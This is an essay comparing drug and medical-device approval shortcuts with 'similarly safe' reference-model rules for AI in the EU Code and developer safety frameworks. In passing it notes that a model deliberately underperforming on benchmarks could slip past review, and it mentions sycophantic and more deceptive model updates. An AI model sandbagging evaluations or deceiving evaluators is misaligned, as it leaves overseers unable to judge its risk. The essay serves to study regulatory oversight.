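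Ranbaxy's record of harm was also misleading. On May 13, 2013, its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony counts, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and lying to the government (Eban, 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*). The company had distributed the drugs in 2005 and 2006, at least two years before the FDA stopped its reviews. It agreed to pay $500 million, made up of a $130 million fine, a $20 million forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) calls this the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to that time.

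Ranbaxy's settlement also resolved a whistleblower lawsuit. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, was due to receive about $48.6 million of the money, according to IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million* (2013). Such rewards give insiders a reason to report fraud that inspectors might take years to find.

Getting off FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* can take even longer than getting caught. The December 2021 revision of the list still included Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory, which the agency had added almost thirteen years earlier. Another company, Hill Dermaceuticals, spent ten years on the list. The agency listed only one Ranbaxy factory because that was the one that had produced the false data.

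### Why dishonesty carries over and safety doesn't

Treating fraud in one of a company's applications as evidence about its others is sound statistics. Suppose that 5% of companies are habitual cheats that falsify half of their applications, and that the rest have false data in only 1% of theirs. Without knowing anything about a company, an evaluator should expect a 3.5% chance that its next application contains false data. If the evaluator finds false data in one application, the chance for the next rises to about 37%. If it checks one application thoroughly and finds it honest, the chance falls only to 2.3%. These figures are invented, but whenever fraud is rare and concentrated in a few companies, finding it will change the estimate much more than finding an honest application. False data strongly suggests that the company is a habitual cheat, whereas an honest application is weak evidence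 because most companies' applications, and even many of the cheats', would pass the check.

A second reason for the difference is that fraud comes from people, incentives and poor controls, which affect every application the organization prepares, while a drug's danger comes largely from its chemistry. A company can report every result truthfully and still have a drug that damages the liver, and nothing about its last drug would reveal this. An evaluator can therefore use a record of honest reporting to decide how far to trust the trial data, but still needs the trials.

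AI developers that misreport test results deserve the same suspicion as drug companies that do so, because one team may produce the results for many models. A developer's safety record might predict the safety of its next model somewhat better than a drug company's record predicts the safety of its next drug, since successive models often share training methods, data and safeguards. But an evaluator would have to check that the new model shares them.

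## Approving a product because it resembles an earlier one

Drug and device regulators have long had ways to check whether a new product shares the important features of an old one. Under abbreviated approval, a company can skip part of the usual evidence by showing that its product is similar to a reference product, an earlier one that the regulator already allows on the market. The regulator relies on what it knows about the earlier product and on a measurement of how closely the new one matches it, and gives little weight to the company's own record. An AI evaluator could treat the eleventh model this way if it closely resembled the tenth.

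### Generic drugs

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created the modern approval route for generic drugs in the United States. The maker of a generic doesn't have to repeat the animal studies or patient trials that showed the original drug to be safe and effective. It must show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and is taken the same way. It must also show bioequivalence, meaning that the drug reaches the bloodstream at about the same rate and in about the same amount as the original.

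In a typical test, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both the generic and the original drug, at different times and in random order. Researchers draw blood repeatedly after each dose to measure total exposure and peak concentration. For each measure, they divide the generic's average by the original's and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio, a range that allows for chance variation. The FDA requires the whole range to lie between 80% and 125%.

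A generic that delivers 20% less of the drug on average would fail, because the whole range must fit within the limits. With 24 volunteers whose readings vary by about 20% from one dose to the next, the range extends roughly 10% either side of the measured ratio, so the ratio must be between about 88% and 113%. A smaller or less careful study produces a wider range and is harder to pass, which gives the company a reason to measure well. Davit, Nwakama and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs*, reviewed 2,070 of these studies and found that generics differed from the originals by about 4% on average.

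Abbreviated approval works for generic drugs because the active ingredient is the same molecule as in the original. Doctors already know what it does once it is in the blood, so the main open question is how much gets there and how fast, which the test measures. The process can still fail if a company cheats, as the generic drug scandal showed.

The reference product also stays fixed. The FDA normally compares each generic with the original drug, not another generic. Otherwise, each of five successive generics could deliver 5% less than the one before. Each step would look harmless, but the fifth generic would deliver only 77% of the original dose, which is outside the limits.

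In 2006 the FDA approved a 300 mg generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, called Budeprion XL, that nobody had tested, based on a test of the 150 mg tablet. Patients complained that the generic didn't work as well. The FDA eventually paid for a test of the 300 mg tablet, found in 2012 that it was not equivalent to Wellbutrin XL, and had it taken off the market. The 150 mg and 300 mg generics came from the same company and had the same ingredient and much the same design, but they differed in a way that only a direct test could reveal.

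### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

In 1976, Congress gave the FDA broad power to review medical devices before sale. The riskiest new devices need a full application, usually with clinical trials. Most other devices that need review go through a shorter route named after section 510(k) of the law. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the company's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. Most 510(k) applications contain no clinical trial.

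Devices already on sale in 1976 could stay on the market, and they became the first reference devices even though the FDA had never assessed most of them. Each device the agency clears can then serve as the reference for a later application. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described this process, known as 510(k), as "focused on equivalence, not safety." It noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a full application.

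A generic drug and a new hip implant are both "equivalent" to an older product, but the word means much less for the implant. Its shape, size and materials may all differ from the reference device's, and no single measurement can show how these differences will affect a patient ten years later. If each device only has to resemble the one before it, the differences can also add up until the latest device is very different from any that has been tested in patients.

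Regulators cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, because it resembled earlier devices. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its claims of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Surgeons had largely stopped using some of the early metal-on-metal hips among those devices because they failed too often. The manufacturer, DePuy, did not have to test the ASR XL in patients before selling it. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. British data showed that around one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

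Surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse has a similar history. *Trials of Transvaginal Mesh Devices for Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) found that 61 devices descended from two that the FDA had cleared in 1985 and 1996. None of the 61 had clinical trial evidence when the FDA cleared it, and where a randomized trial followed, it typically appeared about five years later. The manufacturer of the 1996 device recalled it in 1999, but its descendants stayed on sale. In 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining companies to stop selling mesh for this use because they had not shown that it was reasonably safe and effective.

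### What happens when the reference device fails

The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, reviewed the 510(k) route at the FDA's request. Its 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that the route could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness as long as the legal test was similarity to an earlier device. The report advised the FDA to replace the route instead of repairing it, but the FDA kept it. The report also found too little data to tell whether devices cleared this way were generally unsafe.

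Two studies in JAMA in 2023 supplied some of the missing data. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, by Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, examined 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the most serious category, for products with a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death. The researchers identified the reference devices for 127 of the 156, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had relied on a device with a Class I recall of its own. Compared with matched controls, devices with such a reference were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall.

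Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had also supported the clearance of 265 later devices, and nearly half of those 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

In the other study, Everhart, Sen and colleagues examined 35,176 devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Of these, 11.4% had at least one recall in either of the two more serious classes. Recalls were more likely for devices whose reference devices had also been recalled.

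These results don't prove that a flawed reference device causes the later failure. Ventilators and infusion pumps are riskier than most devices, so every generation of them may have more recalls, and matching removes only part of this difference. Even if it doesn't cause the later failure, a recalled reference device is a strong warning sign for an evaluator deciding which products to examine closely. US law bars a device from serving as a reference if the FDA has forced it off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, but not if the company recalled it voluntarily.

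### The case for the 510(k) route

Defenders of the 510(k) route point out that serious failures are rare. Ralph Hall, a law professor who presented his findings to the Institute of Medicine's committee, calculated that fewer than 0.5% of 510(k) applications had led to a Class I recall.

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011), which critics often cite, found that 80 of 113 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009, or 71%, involved devices cleared through the 510(k) route. But that route handles nearly all new devices. The US Government Accountability Office counted more than 13,500 applications through it in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, compared with 217 original applications for full review. Per application, devices that went through full review had more high-risk recalls. Full review deals with the most dangerous devices, such as heart valves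 and implanted defibrillators, so its higher recall rate doesn't show that it is useless.

In a 2010 industry-backed survey by Josh Makower and colleagues, companies put the average cost of bringing a device to market at $31 million through the 510(k) route and $94 million through full premarket approval. Devices improve through many small changes, and a company that had to run a new trial for each might leave a known flaw in place. AI developers could make the same argument about updates that fix a safety problem.

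This is a good defense of a shortcut for small changes, but it doesn't justify changing the reference device with every product or continuing to use one that has failed. The FDA seems to agree in part. In 2018 it reported that nearly 20% of 510(k) clearances relied on a reference device more than ten years old. Its nonbinding 2023 draft guidance recommends that companies choose reference devices that have performed as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

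### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

Appendix 2 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also lets a company skip some of the Code's requirements for a new model if it shows that the model is similar to a "safe reference model." The company must show this separately for each large-scale risk. The Code always requires companies to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

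A model can serve as a safe reference for one of these risks if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the publication of the Code's safety chapter in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models.
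- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
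- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

The company must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to use independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for its most capable models.

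The company must still assess the model itself and send the AI Office a report justifying the claim of similarity. The shortcut is therefore narrower than the one for generic drugs, whose makers skip patient trials altogether. It mainly removes outside scrutiny, and the company that benefits decides whether its model qualifies. The AI Office does not have to approve the justification before release, whereas the FDA must accept the evidence of bioequivalence before a generic drug can go on sale.

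The conditions for this shortcut do not include the company's track record, so it is not a form of reputational credit. The reference model can belong to another company if the new model's developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the reference model's weights, so a newcomer could in principle qualify.

Models released before the safety chapter can act as references without going through its full assessment, much as medical devices from before 1976 did. A statement by the chairs, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the advanced models on the market at the time. The benchmark condition limits which models can qualify, since a new model must score no higher than the old one. A frontier model from late 2026 could hardly qualify by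 comparison with o3. But a small, cheap model that only matches o3 might qualify, and its low cost could let far more people use it.

### A large model and its smaller sibling

The shortcut is most useful when a company releases several sizes of a model together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on the comparison between them.

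In the following example, a company has fully assessed a large model and wants to release a smaller one trained on the large model's answers. To save money, the company runs the small model without the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. It has also trained the small model for friendly conversation, which has made the model more persuasive. The scores are invented, and a higher score means a greater ability to do harm.

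| Risk | Large model | Small model | Does the small model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 70%, with a filter | 61%, without a filter | No, because the missing filter could increase the risk |
| Cyberattacks | 55% | 54% | Yes, if the measurement is precise enough |
| Manipulation | 48% | 52% | No, unless the company can show that the gain doesn't matter |
| Loss of control | 40% | 33% | Yes, if the company knows of no worse behavior |

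The company needs outside evaluators for biological weapons and manipulation, but not for the other two risks. It also has to keep reporting every six months if the small model is among its most capable, because the model does not qualify for every risk. The biology result shows that lower scores aren't enough, since the small model contains less information about pathogens but will provide what it has.

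The models' cyberattack scores are almost equal, but they may be too imprecise to show that the models are about equally capable. If each model answered 200 randomly chosen questions, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would extend about eight points either way. The small model could then be seven points better at cyberattacks, even though it scored one point lower. With 2,000 questions each, its largest plausible lead would be less than two points. The drug regulators' method would be to set a limit in advance, such as three points, and require the whole interval to stay below it. The small model would fail with 200 questions and pass with 2,000. The Code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size.

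Poor testing causes a more serious problem, because a badly run AI benchmark makes the new model look weaker and therefore easier to approve, whereas a badly run bioequivalence study is hard to pass. The same happens if the model deliberately underperforms. If the benchmark is so easy that both models score 98%, the new one may be far more capable without scoring any higher. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and thorough elicitation, but the company may have good commercial reasons to test less thoroughly.

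The condition on known differences has a similar weakness, because a company knows only about the differences it has looked for. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and a company in that position could sincerely claim to know of no difference.

### If the reference model loses its status

Suppose researchers discover four months after release that the large model is much better at cyberattacks than anyone thought and that its risks are unacceptable. It can no longer serve as a safe reference. Under the Code, the company has six months to find another suitable reference for the small model or to complete everything it skipped, including the outside evaluation.

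This is much stricter than the 510(k) route, under which the descendants of a recalled device can stay on sale and serve as the basis for clearing new ones indefinitely. But six months is long enough for OpenAI, at its recent pace, to release about three more models. Other parts of the Code should take effect sooner. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is a reason to update the small model's safety report within a reasonable time, and the company must restrict or withdraw the small model if it finds the risk unacceptable. The six-month limit therefore applies only to replacing the missing evidence. During that period, though, the company would be judging the small model's danger without the outside evaluation it had skipped because of a mistaken comparison.

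### A chain of small upgrades

Suppose the company fully assesses one version of a model and then releases ten upgrades. Each raises the cyberattack score by two points, and the company treats any gain of up to three points as negligible. If it compares each upgrade only with the one before, none needs a full assessment, although the tenth scores 20 points higher than the version that outsiders tested. If it compares each upgrade with the last fully assessed version, the second upgrade is four points ahead and needs a full assessment. That upgrade then becomes the new reference, so every second upgrade needs a full assessment.

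The Code appears to require the stricter comparison. Unless it predates the Code, a reference model must itself have completed the full assessment. Under the rule on losing a reference, the parts that a similar model skipped count as parts of that full assessment. This implies that such a model hasn't completed it and can't serve as a reference for the next one. But the Code does not state this outright, and a company could argue that its model completed every step that applied to it, since the Code excused the others. The AI Office could settle the matter with one sentence of guidance, and the history of hip implants and surgical mesh is a good reason to do so.

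The glossary also helps by specifying that these comparisons are between single versions of a model, so a company can't argue that a new version is safe because the "model family" is safe. It has to name the version it is using as a reference, which includes that version's tools and safeguards as well as its weights.

Even comparing each upgrade with a fixed reference reveals only the changes that someone measures. Over ten upgrades, a model's cyberattack score could stay the same while the model became steadily more likely to ignore a user's limits. A cautious company would therefore repeat its behavioral tests for every upgrade, even if it left the costly tests of dangerous abilities for larger changes.

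### When developers reassess their own models

The leading developers have their own rules on how much a model can change before it needs a new assessment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first outside release of a new frontier model, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs one only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

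To decide whether a version has improved, Google compares it with the last version that had a full assessment, which prevents the gradual drift in the example above. The company looks at the model's origins, size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its danger tests. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the levels it considers dangerous, so that a model that improves between full assessments should trigger a warning before it reaches those levels. The gap between the two depends on how fast Google expects its models to improve, and the framework allows for more frequent tests if progress speeds up.

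OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and any major agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only staff use it. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and OpenAI's internal safety group can then ask for deeper ones, such as laboratory studies or attacks by experts. OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it has already built and tested for earlier ones.

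The framework covers smaller updates and distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers, only if their capabilities have increased "unexpectedly" and significantly. This is somewhat circular, since a company may need to test an update to discover such an increase. According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI has distilled, fine-tuned (trained further) or compressed from one below its "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the updated framework overall but criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

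The footnote made more sense in April 2025, when OpenAI considered all of its models too weak to pose severe risks in the areas it tracked. It doesn't apply to models derived from one above the "High" threshold, such as GPT-6.2 Astra for AI self-improvement, so it will apply to fewer new releases as more of OpenAI's models cross that threshold. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

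Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a schedule. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report covering all of its publicly released models, and it can analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. If it determines that a model used only by staff poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish that analysis.

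| Developer | When it must do a new assessment or analysis | What it compares the new model with |
|---|---|---|
| Google | First outside release of a new frontier model; later versions if a material improvement could undermine the case for safety | The last version with a full assessment |
| OpenAI | Every frontier model planned for release; smaller updates with an unexpectedly large increase in capability | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards |
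| Anthropic | Every three to six months; sooner for a significantly more capable model | All models whose risks it has analyzed in public |

Anthropic's reporting schedule should catch gradual drift, because the next report will cover many small upgrades even if none of them triggers a separate analysis. However, a model could be in public use for months before that report. The baseline can also move too easily between reports. A public analysis in a system card is enough to move it, and the policy sets no minimum depth for that analysis, so a brief discussion of one model could raise the baseline for the next.

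All three companies largely decide for themselves what key words such as "material" and "significantly" mean. They also rely mainly on increases in capability to decide when to review a model again. They often do more than these rules require, as the many tests in OpenAI's addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra show. But a version that is no more capable than the last and much easier to jailbreak would not clearly trigger a new capability assessment at Google or a separate risk analysis at Anthropic.

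Under the Code's broader test, a material change in a model's capabilities, tendencies, tools or use can require a new safety report. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the report and the full assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Code, differs from it on when a six-monthly update can be skipped. Both documents allow this if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company will release a more capable one within a month. The Code also allows it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed, whereas OpenAI's framework mentions only "material" changes to capabilities. OpenAI's wording would therefore let it skip an update that the Code requires if a model had become more deceptive but no more capable, unless the company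 judged that the change had undermined its case for safety.

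## Certifying the company instead of the product: the FDA's software pilot

The FDA faced much the same problem with updates to medical software that evaluators now face with AI models. The agency's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the working model for a new kind of review, says that companies change hardware devices every few months or years, but software every few weeks or months. Reviewing every version could delay repairs that patients need, while letting updates through without review could introduce faults into a safe product.

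In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot to test whether it could review a company once and then ask for less evidence about each of its products. It chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson, according to Healthcare Dive. Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019) also lists the drug company Roche. The pilot covered software with a medical purpose of its own, such as an app that treats insomnia, but not software that runs a hardware device. It ended in September 2022 and is the closest thing to a real trial of developer-level approval, although the FDA never certified a company.

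### How precertification would have worked

The process would have started with an "excellence appraisal." FDA staff would have judged the company on five principles: product quality, patient safety, responsible clinical evaluation, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture," which meant looking for problems and learning from them. The FDA reported in mid-2019 that its trial appraisals took three or four days each. The teams included experts in software, clinical work, premarket review, compliance and business operations. They followed selected products through the development process with the staff who had worked on them, and asked for figures showing that each step worked.

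Companies could largely choose these figures themselves. In one of the FDA's examples, a company tracks how often old bugs return after an update, which is a sensible check. In another, it tracks how fast changes reach the market and whether users like the new features. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update might have scored well on both.

A company could also choose which part of its business the FDA would appraise. This made sense because two divisions of a large company may work very differently. But the appraisers would have had to check that no team outside the chosen part, such as a shared security department, affected the products made within it.

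The FDA proposed two levels of precertification. Level 1 was for companies that did well on all five principles but had a limited track record, and it would have let them sell certain lower-risk software without premarket review. The appraisal dealt mainly with present practices, so even a company with no medical device on the market could reach Level 1. Level 2 also required a "proven track record" and would have given a large benefit in return, by extending the exemption to certain moderate-risk software.

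Other software from a certified company would go through a "streamlined review." The company would still submit its clinical data, test results, hazard analysis and an account of likely cyberattacks on the product. It could leave out most of the paperwork on how it develops software, since the appraisers had already examined its development process.

After release, the company would monitor how its products performed and send the FDA regular summaries, perhaps every quarter. Recurring harm to patients, a merger or a major reorganization could trigger a new appraisal. A move into a new area of medicine could also trigger one, though it might be shorter. Similarly, an AI evaluator could reappraise a developer whose new model has a dangerous ability that none of its earlier models had.

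### What the FDA tested

The FDA first tried the idea on old applications. Its staff wrote a mock appraisal summary based on visits to the nine companies and on public comments. They then gave experienced reviewers the summary and the product-specific parts of past applications, and asked whether these were enough for a decision. Mulero (2019), in *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot*, reports that the agency picked the applications at random from different product areas. The reviewers generally said they could reach a decision, and the FDA called the approach feasible.

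This was a weak test. The mock summary did not describe the companies that had made the products, so the test could not show whether reviewers can learn anything about software from an appraisal of the real company that made it. The FDA also reported that reviewers could decide, but not how often their decisions matched the original ones or how many applications there were.

The second test compared the two routes on new products. Under the FDA's test plan, a companion to the working model, one team would see the appraisal and a shortened application, with the rest of the company's file hidden. The team could ask to see any hidden part it needed. The agency would then review the full application in the ordinary way and base its official decision on that review, so the experiment could not put an unsafe product on the market. The first product submitted in the pilot was Somryst, an insomnia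 treatment from Pear Therapeutics.

The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports mixed results. Reviewers found the appraisals useful as background, but they still needed the documents connecting a product's clinical evidence to its intended use. They also varied in which hidden documents they needed to reach a result comparable with ordinary review. If the documents needed differ from case to case, a regulator can't write a general rule on what certified companies may leave out. The companies had many measures of usability and of how they handled safety risks, but the FDA had more trouble finding measures of whether the software improved health.

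The FDA never gave a total for this test either. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), says only that "few devices" were available. Even a perfect result from the nine companies would have proved little. If each had passed an appraisal and then submitted one sound product, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of flawed products from such companies would still have been 28%.

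The FDA also needed some companies that would do badly, to test whether appraisals could distinguish good developers from bad ones, but such companies have little reason to volunteer. And it was comparing one set of reviewers' judgments with another, so if the two routes had always agreed, precertification would have matched the existing standard and missed any faults that ordinary review misses.

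The test plan also set a low bar for success. The FDA would consider the model confirmed once it had gone several applications without needing changes, which measures stability rather than accuracy. The plan even stated in advance that by the end the agency "will have demonstrated" that the evidence met the legal requirements.

### What the FDA concluded in 2022

The FDA concluded that it could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. For moderate-risk devices, it found that appraisals could not always replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity, which it considered especially valuable for novel and higher-risk products. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, reads this as support for keeping premarket review of moderate-risk devices even when a company has passed an appraisal stricter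 than the ordinary manufacturing rules.

The FDA also found it hard to standardize the appraisals. It collected 250 performance measures and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects and "rollbacks," in which a company withdraws an update and restores the previous version. Such figures are difficult to compare across companies, because one with many rollbacks may test its updates badly or may react faster than its rivals when something goes wrong. The agency had begun without fixed criteria so that it could learn which ones mattered, but this left the early appraisals too vague to support regulatory decisions.

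Reviewers also had trouble with short summaries of the appraisals, which raised more questions than they answered. The FDA found that reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company was certified, which they would accept without further checking, or a detailed report to examine alongside the product. But Lenz points out that a detailed report could be as much work to write as the documents it replaces. An AI evaluator would probably have the same trouble as the FDA's reviewers with a one-page summary of a developer's safety culture.

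Some of the findings supported appraising companies. The FDA learned more from figures showing that a company's procedures worked over time than from the written procedures. It also found that some information about software development applies to many of a company's products, so reviewers could assess it once and use it again. The agency suggested that a future system could include appraisals of companies at every level of risk, with product reviews concentrating on clinical performance, cybersecurity and whatever else an appraisal can't reveal.

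### Legal obstacles and missing evidence

The FDA gave a legal reason for ending the program, which it said was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities." Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith had questioned the agency's legal authority for the program in an October 2018 letter, which also asked how the agency would protect patients. In its working model three months later, the FDA acknowledged that the full program might need a new law.

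To stay within existing law, the FDA planned to authorize the pilot's products through De Novo, a route for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA explained in its legal plan for the pilot that a De Novo decision also sets rules for later devices of the same type. If the agency had written parts of the appraisal into those rules, they would have applied to competitors outside the pilot. Paperwork law also limited the pilot's size. A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more companies, so the FDA stopped at nine.

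New legislation could have solved some of the pilot's problems, but not all of them.

| Problem | Could a new law solve it? |
|---|---|
| Only nine companies took part | Yes |
| Rules made for the pilot would bind other companies | Yes |
| The FDA could not demand extra data from participants | Yes |
| Companies measured their performance in different ways | Partly. A law could require common measures, but someone would have to find good ones |
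| Appraisals did not establish a product's clinical performance or cybersecurity | No |

With more legal authority, the FDA could have run a larger and better pilot. It would still have needed evidence that a good appraisal of a company predicts a safe product, and the pilot it ran produced very little.

### The case for trying again

Supporters think the FDA gave up too early. In *Digital Health Precertification*, Steve Silverman, who once headed the agency's compliance work on devices, calls for Congress to back a revival. FDA official O'Leary, quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to replace "episodic" oversight with continuous oversight and to learn from the organization as well as the product. A reviewer who sees a product only before release can't know how quickly its maker will repair a fault two years later. Appraisals and regular reports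 could help with that, whether or not they also earn the company a lighter premarket review.

In *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022), the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson, a longtime critic, agrees that digital health needs a new route to market but says the agency wasted years on a design it should have known it had no power to carry out. Al-Faruque adds that appraisals favor established companies, which have more data to show. Level 1 would have only partly offset newcomers' disadvantage, because they would still have needed a review for moderate-risk products that Level 2 companies could sell without one.

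### Approving changes in advance

Thompson preferred another idea that the FDA had published in 2019, under which a company explains in advance how its software will change and how it will test each change. Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022, three months after the pilot ended, and the FDA now calls the company's document a predetermined change control plan. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* describes the 2024 version of the FDA's guidance for AI devices and a draft that extends the idea to other devices. The FDA issued the current version for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

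Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the changes the company intends to make, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Suppose an app looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and its maker wants to retrain it every few months on images from more hospitals. The plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of X-rays, without raising more false alarms than the original. The FDA reviews the plan together with the app. The company can then release the updates that the plan covers without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. To make the app detect pneumonia as well, the company has to apply again.

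This speeds up updates without giving credit for a track record, because every version has to pass a test the regulator accepted in advance. But the company runs the test itself, so the FDA still depends on its honesty. The method also works only for changes the company can describe beforehand. An AI developer could write such a plan for retraining a safety filter, but could hardly write one for a new frontier model whose abilities it doesn't yet know.

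### The radiology petition of 2025

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes AI software for radiology, asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of image-reading software from 510(k) clearance if the manufacturer already had at least one clearance for a related product. The other conditions included monitoring after release, openness about the product and training for users (Federal Register, 2025). The proposal relied more heavily on past approvals than precertification had, because it required no appraisal of the company.

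Harrison.ai could cite a good record of its own. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that the company has received eight clearances covering 12 uses since its first in 2022. The company's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* argues that regulation is holding back a useful technology, because the United States could be short of 42,000 radiologists by 2033 while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology there. RSNA, a society of radiologists, agreed that the petition described real difficulties but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful.

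The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's reply that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind even the cleared device. The company may also use or need different methods for its next product. Software that marks suspicious spots, for example, requires different tests from software that estimates how likely a spot is to be cancer.

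The FDA also looked back at every application it had cleared over several years for one type of image-reading software. It had put all of them on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with how the company had tested the product or with the results. Many of these companies already had an earlier authorization. The holds show that experienced companies were still submitting inadequate evidence, which the FDA would not have seen under the exemption. They don't show that the products were dangerous, since all of them were eventually cleared.

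Monitoring after release would not have made up for the missing review. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would notice if a change made the software worse, because they look at the same images. The FDA replied that a doctor reading a mammogram often can't tell whether the software's warning is correct without a biopsy. It also objected that companies would have judged the risks and designed the monitoring themselves, and the agency would have had no way to evaluate each plan. It recommended predetermined change control plans instead.

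## What AI developers' records contain and how well they predict

The FDA could check the radiology petition against its own files on past applications. An AI regulator starting a file on each frontier developer today would have to rely mostly on outside scorecards, company statements and news reports.

### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary AI safety commitments with the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers. They then searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately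 scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

A company's score depends on what it has published, so a zero may mean that it broke its promise or only that it did not publish what it did. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, but a company may have good security reasons for not describing its defenses. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

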